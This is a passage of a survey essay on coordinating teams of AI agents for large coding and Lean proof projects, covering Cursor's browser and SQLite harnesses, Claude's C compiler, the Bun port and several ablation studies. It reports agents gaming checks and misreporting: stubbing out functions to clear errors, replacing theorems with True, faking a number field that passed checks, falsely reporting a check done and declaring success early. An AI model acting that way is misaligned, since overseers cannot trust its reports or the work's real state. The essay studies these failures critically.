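A 99% pass rate on the test suites turned out to be a poor predictor of how the compiler would handle other programs. John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs. Regehr (2026) cites a user's report that Claude's compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. One fault involved negating unsigned numbers. In C, negating 8 as an unsigned 32-bit number gives 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as −8.

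Regehr shrank each failing program to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 further tests with each tool found no more cases where the compiler generated wrong code. He describes the faults as mistakes a person would make by not reading the C standard carefully, and doubts that a serious compiler would contain them.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, found a competent textbook design but thought several choices served to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike its tests. It did at first, but 11 small repairs would not have been enough if the agents had fitted the whole design to the test suites. Csmith and YARPGen cover only part of C, though, and Regehr expects more faults in the rest.

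### Cursor's shared file, and agents that avoided hard tasks

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, started its browser project with a single agent and went through several designs. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes what went wrong with each.

| Design | What happened |
|---|---|
| One agent, which a person told to "keep going" | It lost track of its work and announced success far too early |
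| A dependency graph of tasks, with a person starting an agent for each | More output, but agents couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole |
| Equal agents with one shared file | Long waits for the lock, and nobody took on large tasks |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker delayed everyone, and the plan could not adapt |
| One lead agent that planned continuously, with workers | The lead had too many jobs, did work itself and stopped starting other agents |
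| Planners that can appoint subplanners, with workers | Ran for a week without intervention |

In the third design, the file recorded what every agent was doing, and an agent had to lock it before making a change. Agents kept the lock too long, forgot to release it or edited the file without it. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. For example, if each agent holds the lock for 20 minutes of every hour of work, three agents use up the whole hour and the other 17 wait. Carlini avoided this by giving each task its own lock file, so an agent that found one task taken could immediately start another.

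Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a difficult feature from start to finish, and the project went long periods without progress.

Carlini's agents had no assigned areas either, but he doesn't report this problem. One possible reason is that a difficult test stays on the list of failures until an agent fixes it, whereas agents working on a browser can always find something easier to improve. This is a guess, because the projects also used different models.

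### Planners, workers and the integrator

In Cursor's final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide its part further. A worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, then sends the planner that requested the task a report of what it did, what it found and any concerns. Workers never communicate with one another.

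*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a team of agents worked on CSS, the language that controls a web page's appearance. The team had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress. At the peak, several large machines ran about 300 agents each. Lin told Willison that most commits (saved changes) caused no conflict because the planners had given the workers separate parts of the code.

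Cursor removed the integrator, an agent that checked and merged every worker's changes, because it was a bottleneck. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, much as RepoProver's agents waited for the merge queue. After the removal, workers added their changes directly to the shared branch and resolved conflicts themselves.

Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole project while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote one another's work. Without this requirement, the agents made up to about 1,000 commits an hour, and according to Lin the number of errors stayed small and steady. He recommends keeping a separate clean branch, where an agent regularly repairs a snapshot for release.

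### A browser that did not compile

Cursor announced on 14 January that its agents had written more than a million lines of browser code in about a week. Two days later, a blogger tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly.

This is compatible with Lin's steady error rate. If the shared branch always contains a few dozen errors, the whole program never compiles, even if agents fix each error within minutes. At the peak rate, the agents also made 100 commits in only six minutes. But the criticism is still valid, because Cursor published the code without a version people could run.

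Lin replied on the forum Hacker News, as wilsonzlin, that the repository was a place to develop the harness. He said the harness could leave the code incomplete for a while but did converge, and added a newer version that fixed the build. Willison then got the browser to work (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). In the later demonstration, it displayed Wikipedia and CNN slowly, and without JavaScript because an agent had switched off the unfinished JavaScript engine.

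Critics also objected to the claim that the agents had built the browser "from scratch". For example, it used an existing library for two kinds of page layout, and parts of another browser engine, Servo. Lin answered that the agents were writing most of the major components themselves and that his instructions had never ruled out such libraries. One agent had added an existing JavaScript engine rather than wait for the agents writing a new one. A later run had a list of forbidden libraries, which solved the problem.

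Gregory Terzian, a browser engineer who answered wilsonzlin on the forum, accepted that the agents had done more than connect libraries, but called the result "a uniquely bad design". He said the central loop for drawing pages did not follow the web's specifications and could never support a real browser. Lin partly conceded the point in his follow-up post, writing that the first simple version had an architecture unfit for a full browser, which he blamed on the original instructions. Another Cursor engineer told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

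The blogger then built a basic browser with a single Codex agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's browser. Cursor's agents were attempting a much larger browser, so the comparison exaggerates how much of their code was unnecessary. The smaller browser does show that displaying ordinary pages doesn't require thousands of agents.

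### SQLite with the old and new harnesses

Cursor's next published experiment had much better measurements. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared the old harness with a redesigned one, using the same models and time limit for both. Agents had to write a version of the database SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Cursor graded the results with a suite of millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about.

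| Measure | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly after four hours, range over four model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Commits in the first two hours, Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
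| Lines of code, Fable 5 planning for Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The old Grok run had more conflicts than commits, and Cursor stopped it in less than two hours. Its planners had unknowingly duplicated one another's work, and three of the 54 packages were for SQL, the database's query language.

In the new harness, planners must make sure that no two branches of the plan decide the same question. They record design decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checks the code's references to these documents. When two workers' changes conflict, a third agent merges them. If a file grows too large, the system blocks further changes until an agent splits it. Reviewers look for mistakes using different information, such as only the code or the worker's entire record. Agents also maintain a short guide that every new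 agent receives.

Cursor made these changes together, and Lin reports no repeated runs, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Cursor also built both harnesses and graded the results. Its custom version-control program probably wasn't what helped. Cursor wrote it to handle 1,000 commits a second, but the new Grok run made only about 1,000 commits in two hours, which git could easily handle.

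With Fable 5 planning, both harnesses eventually answered every query correctly, but the old one needed more than six times as much code. This is the clearest evidence so far that poor coordination can make a program several times longer; the evidence from the Fermat and Riemann code was only suggestive. A short program may still be incomplete. For example, a database could answer every query correctly but lose data in a power cut, and comparing answers would not reveal this.

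Separating planners from workers also saved money, because a cheap model could do most of the work. The run cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles, but $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as the planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker. The workers accounted for $411 of that smaller total. A chart in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* shows a cost of $20,057 with Fable 5 in both roles and $2,234 when it only planned.

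### Sixteen thousand compiler errors as a task list

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes a project at Anthropic to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. With tests already in place, up to 64 Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines in 11 days.

The work was divided by file, since each of the 1,448 original files needed a Rust counterpart. Agents followed a shared guide to translating Zig patterns, and two reviewers checked each change without seeing the writer's reasoning. The first full attempt went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing one working copy ran git commands that hid or erased one another's changes. Sumner then banned those commands.

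None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A program grouped them by package and file and divided them among the agents. Some agents made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty stubs, much as AutoformBot's workers had replaced theorems with True. Sumner told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

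The agents then worked through Bun's existing test suite of about a million checks, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The Decoder gives the cost as about $165,000. By July, Willison had found the Rust version in the released copy of Claude Code, so people were already relying on it. Bun was an unusually favourable case because the agents had a working original and a thorough test suite.

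### Tests and proofs as shared signals

Agents on Prove2Me can rely on a lemma once Lean has accepted it. A passing test is less reliable because it covers only the inputs somebody chose, and a later change elsewhere in the code can make it fail. Near the end of Carlini's project, his agents frequently broke working features when they made changes, until he added automatic checks on every new commit.

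Tests divide work among agents well when each failure points to a different part of the program. If one test covers everything, as compiling the Linux kernel does, agents need something to stand in for the parts they are not working on. Carlini's agents used GCC for this, much as Lean users put `sorry` in place of a missing proof. But some of the kernel files worked separately and failed in combination, which does not happen with finished lemmas.

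| Defect | Lean's kernel | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result in a case nobody tried | Caught, if the statement covers the case | Missed |
| Parts that work separately but not together | Caught | Missed until a test runs both |
| A specification that doesn't match what people want | Missed | Missed, unless an expected answer exposes it |
| Duplicate code or poor design | Missed | Missed |
| Slow code | Mostly missed | Caught, if a test has a time limit |

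Tests miss wrong results in human-written compilers too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found with Csmith, and every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The researchers also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof for most of its translation steps, and found no errors in the proved part. But such a proof requires an exact formal definition of what a C program should do. Cursor's agents had only prose specifications for much of the browser, so they would have had to formalize those correctly before proving anything about the code.

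## Experiments that vary coordination and hold the model fixed

Researchers can measure how much a coordination tool contributes with an ablation, which removes or changes one part of a system and keeps the model and the task the same. Anthropic's Fermat runs and Prove2Me's missions don't provide this measurement, because the model or other things may have changed along with the tools. Nobody has published an ablation for a proof of a million lines or more, but researchers have tested task lists, plans, reviewers, message channels and shared notes on smaller Lean projects and on ordinary programming.

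### Task lists and plans in Lean projects

In *LeanFlow*, Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026) had an agent formalize the proofs in two short papers. One is about Pythagorean triples. The other proves that the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a probability distribution (the Cramér–Wold theorem). Every run on a given paper started from the same Lean statements and could make up to 2,000 model calls.

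In the full system, a program called the queue chose the next lemma, gave the agent only that lemma, and recorded failed attempts. The researchers removed the queue, the specialized Lean tools, or both. Without the queue, a script kept the agent running and the agent decided what to work on. The table lists the number of calls each run needed.

| Setup | Kimi-K2.6, triples | Kimi-K2.6, Cramér–Wold | GPT-5.5, triples | GPT-5.5, Cramér–Wold |
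|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and Lean tools | 1,043 | 1,278 | 258 | 495 |
| Queue, ordinary terminal | 1,561 | failed | 277 | 959 |
| No queue, Lean tools | failed | failed | 568 | 448 |
| No queue, ordinary terminal | failed | failed | 984 | 476 |

Kimi-K2.6 never finished without the queue. GPT-5.5 always finished with or without it, but on the first paper the queue cut the text it read from 45 million tokens to 14 million. GPT-5.5 also finished five further projects about algorithms in both conditions, and the full system needed the fewest calls on only two of them.

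Each result comes from a single run, so a difference like 448 versus 495 calls means little. Only one prover worked at a time. The queue helped that agent keep track of its own work, but the experiment can't show whether several agents would have needed it more.

For the first paper, Milikić and colleagues also tried skipping the plan and the review of statements. In this single example, the unreviewed draft compiled, but it described the solutions as functions that take rational values, while the paper is about polynomials.

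Removing the plan did more damage in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), where agents try to sharpen known numerical bounds starting from a partly formalized blueprint. On one problem, an agent with the same model and tools but no blueprint wrote 5,646 lines of valid Lean and spent its budget trying to rebuild the missing plan. The blueprint contained mathematics as well as organization, so removing it also made the problem harder.

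*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a full team project. It runs an old and a new version of its harness on the same paper, which is about infinite series with irrational sums. Each worker agent proves one lemma in a shared blueprint, and a repair agent, the refiner, fixes lemmas that workers report as faulty.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | about 12 days | about 3 days |
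| Problems that agents reported | 137 | 16 |
| Restarts of the blueprint | about 8 | 1 |
| Lines at the end | 12,910 | 8,513 |
| Remaining uses of `sorry` | 26 | 0 |

In the old version, the refiner couldn't see the paper. When a worker got stuck, the refiner invented lemmas that the paper never used, and the blueprint drifted further from the source. Workers could also decline a lemma if they estimated that its proof would exceed a set number of lines, and they began to use this as an excuse. The new refiner reads the paper, and a worker has to name a concrete defect, such as a counterexample, to decline a lemma.

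Zhang and colleagues call this a controlled ablation with exactly two changes, but they also describe others, including a new limit on Lean's computation and two guides for workers. They intervened by hand in the old run and don't state which model it used. They also designed the new version after seeing the old one fail on this same paper. The comparison is therefore a detailed before-and-after account rather than a controlled ablation, but it makes a good case for giving a repair agent the original source.

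LeanMarathon also shows that agents can avoid interfering with one another without Prove2Me's permanent cards, at least in projects of the size it tested. In each project, all of its workers edited one file. They merged 135 changes, up to 16 in a single round, without a merge conflict, because each worker could edit only the area around its own lemma and could not change that lemma's formal statement. This result casts doubt on one argument for Prove2Me. Chen and colleagues argue that filling in `sorry` placeholders in shared files scales badly, partly because agents who edit the same files interfere with one another.

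### Search tools, textbooks and compiler feedback

Arnal and colleagues removed individual tools from agents that each worked alone on a theorem. The table gives the number of theorems solved out of 72, all under the same $200 limit.

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43–44 | 36–38 |
| No dedicated Mathlib search | 44 | 35 |
| No scratchpad for testing code | 45 | 36 |
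| No full build | 39 | 24 |
| Neither scratchpad nor build | 4 | 1 |

The agents needed some way of running Lean, but they could do without the search tool or the textbook. Without the search tool, they could still search Mathlib's files as text, which was evidently good enough. On the full set of 341 theorems, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 with the book's informal proof and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without.

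*VERITAS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that divides proof search among several specialized agents. Most of the roles saved money but did not increase the number of theorems solved. Removing the planning agent, the agent that retrieves lemmas, the automatic tactics or the search tree changed the total by at most two theorems out of roughly 200. Hiding rejected attempts and Lean's error messages reduced the total by four with Claude Haiku 5.5 and by five with GPT-6 Luna.

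These results provide little evidence about search in a shared project. An agent proving one isolated theorem can write its own helper lemmas, and it does no harm if they already exist elsewhere. In the Fermat code, writing lemmas this way produced hundreds of duplicates.

### Teams compared with a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were from the same generation as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Others had a lead agent, direct messages between agents, or both. The last two columns show the relative change in success rate, compared with a single agent, for the best and worst team structures.

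| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Overall, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent. The financial questions divide naturally, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Crafting a diorite wall takes three steps in a fixed order: looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. One team split this work between a researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, although only the crafter was necessary. Proving Lean lemmas whose statements are already agreed is more like answering the financial questions. Choosing definitions that the rest of the project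 will rely on is harder to divide.

Teams and single agents had the same limit on total steps. But Kim and colleagues report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, so in practice the teams had larger budgets.

They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their results fit it poorly. Teams with direct messages gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and teams with a lead agent lost 19% on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time. The threshold calculation also relies on an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

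Pairs of coding agents also did badly in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 652 tasks that each require adding two features to the same code. When two agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 took one feature each, they succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that had to add both.

On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop was unavoidable if each new agent brought another feature, as the benchmark's design suggests. If the features were independent and equally difficult, the 68.6% success rate for two agents would fall to about 57% for three and 47% for four. The rest of the drop suggests that agents in larger teams interfered with one another more.

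Results were very different with newer models and better tools. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave two or four agents a list of tasks to claim and a shared log of findings, with no agent in charge. They compared this system, DeLM, with Codex when the model was GPT-6 Astra and with Claude Code when it was Claude Opus 5.5. They also tested both products with their built-in subagents, which report to a main agent. The table shows accuracy and cost per task.

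| Benchmark and model | One agent | Main agent with subagents | Two DeLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 72%, $9.01 | 72%, $25.80 | 85%, $13.65 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 82%, $20.31 | 80%, $30.88 | 93%, $17.91 |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | 88%, $9.40 | 90%, $24.97 | 98%, $16.83 |
| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 72%, $12.01 | 50%, $19.83 | 88%, $12.15 |

The two rows for Claude Opus 5.5 come close to comparing the pair with a strong single agent on an equal budget, and the pair did better in both. With GPT-6 Astra, the pair cost 50–80% more. The main weakness is the small sample, since each benchmark had only ten tasks and three runs. The researchers also picked tasks that took Codex a long time. With GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, the pair's gain was about as large as the variation in accuracy between runs. The 50% result is partly due to Claude Code quitting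 when it has waited ten idle minutes for subagents.

Adding agents did not always help. Going from two agents to four made DeLM faster but lowered its accuracy in three of the four rows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. That is a weak guide to the best team size, because an agent can also use few tokens by doing little work.

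### Messages between agents and shared records

In CooperBench, the agents could send each other messages at any time but couldn't see each other's code. Messaging took up to 20% of their steps. It significantly reduced merge conflicts with most of the models, but the overall success rate was no better than when the researchers banned messages.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by noting that the agents agreed on who would edit which lines, but often not on how the code should behave. In one case, two agents divided the lines perfectly but never discussed the values their functions should use. In another, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done. The check was missing from the merged code, and the partner had no way to find out before the merge.

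A Lean statement specifies much of what the agents in CooperBench failed to settle. Once two agents share the exact statement of a lemma, one can prove it while the other uses it, without discussing their work. If the first agent falsely reports that the proof is finished, checking it in Lean will expose the error. Agents in a Lean project should therefore need fewer messages than those in CooperBench, provided they have already agreed on the definitions.

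Mao and colleagues tested their shared log by removing one feature at a time. The table shows how fast two agents finished Terminal-Bench tasks compared with one.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54× | 2.02× |
| Agents publish only finished work | 0.98× | 0.93× |
| Agents can't see who is doing what | 0.87× | 0.82× |
| Direct messages replace the log | 1.09× | 1.03× |

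With any one of these features removed, two agents were about as fast as one, or slower. Hiding who was working on what did the most harm, because agents started overlapping jobs. In one run of the full system, an agent saw that another had just claimed the same search for the best dimensions of an optical device, so it stopped its own search and worked on the device's material pattern instead.

However, accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, so the reduced versions remained well ahead of a single agent. Having a second agent to exchange work with seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the shared record mainly saved time.

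### Responsibility for the finished system

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents attends to a goal that no single agent is responsible for. In the main task, agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep spending to at most $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500.

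The two goals conflict. With 28 cases among 100 patients, catching 95% means treating at least 27 people. Even if the program made no mistakes, treating 27 and discharging 73 would cost $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same model, and measured the share of cases each program caught. They ran most combinations about 30 times.

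Teams running Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 for two other models. Team members ran the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4.

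The group tried many remedies:

- **Group chat.** It helped somewhat with the two newest models but did not reliably close the gap.
- **Review.** Dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another and review by the manager all failed, even with instructions to look for safety problems.
- **Shared responsibility.** Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably work either.
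- **A safety lead.** Giving one coder this responsibility, with permission to change any file, worked on three of the five models.
- **A written specification.** A document of safety requirements from the manager helped modestly and inconsistently.
- **Lead and specification together.** This was the only remedy that reliably matched the single agent.

The combination also worked best on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. The initial gaps on this task were smaller, at 3 to 17 points, and neglected checks explained them less well.

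The score measures how agents settle a trade-off, and a program that treated everyone would get the maximum score. All the models were from Anthropic, and another language model labelled the agents' behaviour from transcripts. Still, the results from Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that one agent with the authority to correct any definition would have done more to fix RepoProver's faulty Bender–Knuth map than extra reviewers or a discussion channel.

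### Whether better models still need a harness

A strong model working alone seems to depend less on its harness than a weak one does. Kimi-K2.6 finished only with the task queue, while for GPT-5.5 the queue mostly reduced token use. Arnal and colleagues also ran Opus 5 in both Claude Code and a plain loop, with the same Lean tools and the same $200 limit. Opus 5 solved 218 of 341 theorems in Claude Code and 211 in the plain loop. It solved 20 only in Claude Code and 13 only in the loop, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

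Memory shows the same trend. When a conversation outgrew the model's context window, the loop replaced it with a summary and continued. This raised the number of theorems solved from 79 to 180 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 96 to 179 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Opus 5 gained 11 theorems and GPT-6 Astra gained none. Price may explain part of the difference between models, since $200 buys far fewer tokens from an expensive model.

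Better coordination between agents can help even strong models, since they can't know what another agent has just done unless they get that information from the agent or a program. DeLM's gains came with GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models in any of these studies. Cursor's redesigned harness also made its SQLite code much shorter, even with a model as strong as Fable 5 doing the planning. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender.

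Coordination can also make up for a weaker model. Two DeLM agents running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the accuracy of a single GPT-6 Astra agent on the ten DeepSWE tasks. They were slower but cost $0.33 a task instead of $9.40.

Coordination can't supply mathematics that the agents are unable to build. LeanMarathon failed on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which needs number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The agents defined a fake number field with placeholder values, which passed every automatic check, and then got stuck when later steps needed a real one.

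### From small teams to millions of lines

| Study | Agents at once | Budget | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milikić and colleagues | 1 | 2,000 calls per run | One run per condition on each paper |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least 16 | Not matched | One run of each harness |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 4 | Equal maximum steps, unequal tokens | 20–100 tasks per condition |
| Khatua and colleagues | 2–4 | 100 steps per agent | 652 tasks |
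| Mao and colleagues | 2 or 4 | Not matched, costs reported | Ten tasks on each main benchmark, three runs |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 9 | Not matched | About 30 runs per condition |

The longest Lean development in these studies has 14,592 lines. The Fermat proof is about 700 times as long, at about 10.5 million lines without boilerplate, and some problems appear only at such sizes. Suppose each agent finishes one change an hour and a merge queue takes three minutes to test each change. The queue can handle 20 changes an hour, so two agents will hardly ever wait, and an experiment with two agents would find no benefit from a faster queue. A hundred agents would produce five times as many changes as the queue can handle.

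Shared notes have a similar limit. DeLM's log averaged under 15,000 tokens, so every agent could read all of it. Reading it still took up about 9% of the cost with two GPT-6 Astra agents on Terminal-Bench and 18% with four. If every agent writes a fixed amount and reads everything the others write, total reading grows with the square of the team's size. A project with thirty thousand theorems needs a way to find the few entries that matter, and none of these experiments tested one at that scale.

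Scale doesn't always make coordination harder. A large formal project may have hundreds of independent lemmas to work on at once, while a small programming task may have two or three jobs that overlap. Most of the studies scored only whether the program or proof worked, so they can't show whether a shared graph reduces duplication or makes code easier to maintain.

### The missing experiment

The experiment that would settle most of this gives the same model, theorem and token budget to several differently organized groups of agents. Four arrangements would be enough:

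1. A single agent with notes in files, like Urban's.
2. A team with an ordinary repository, a folder of tasks and a merge queue that tests changes in batches.
3. The same team with a dependency graph that a program updates after every merge.
4. A team with permanent statements and separately compiled proofs, as on Prove2Me.

Comparing the second and third teams would isolate the effect of the graph, and comparing the third and fourth would test Prove2Me's way of storing statements and proofs. People would write the goal, main definitions and milestones beforehand and give them to every team. Otherwise the team with the graph might also get a better plan, which was the flaw in the experiment that removed a blueprint. All teams should also follow the same rules for reviewing statements, since reviews may have helped the successful Fermat run.

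The token budget has to include everything agents read, so that the tokens they use to check the graph or answer messages count toward it. Experimenters also have to record elapsed time separately, because a single agent could use its tokens efficiently and still take months.

Repeated runs are the main expense in these experiments. If one arrangement finishes half the time and another 80% of the time, an experiment needs about 40 runs of each to detect the difference reliably, which could be four runs on each of ten theorems. LeanMarathon's largest run cost $624, so 160 runs of that size would cost about $100,000, which is what it cost to run RepoProver on one textbook.

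Those projects would still be only about 15,000 lines long. A second stage could use fewer repetitions on projects of several hundred thousand lines, such as those Armstrong's collaborators finished in about two days. Plotting milestones reached against tokens used during each run would show whether one arrangement slows down as the code grows, even if all of them eventually finish.

Completion would be the first score. Faithfulness needs a separate score, because a tool can help agents produce more statements that compile but are wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) separates the two when it tests tools for translating statements into Lean, and the same approach would work here. To measure code quality, graders who don't know which arrangement produced the code could count duplicates and the files that break after a Mathlib upgrade. They could also give a fresh agent a related theorem and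 a fixed budget, and measure how much of the existing code it can use.

The experiment should include both a weaker and a stronger model. If the graph helps only the weaker one, teams may soon be able to do without it. The case for building such tools is much stronger if the graph helps both models equally.
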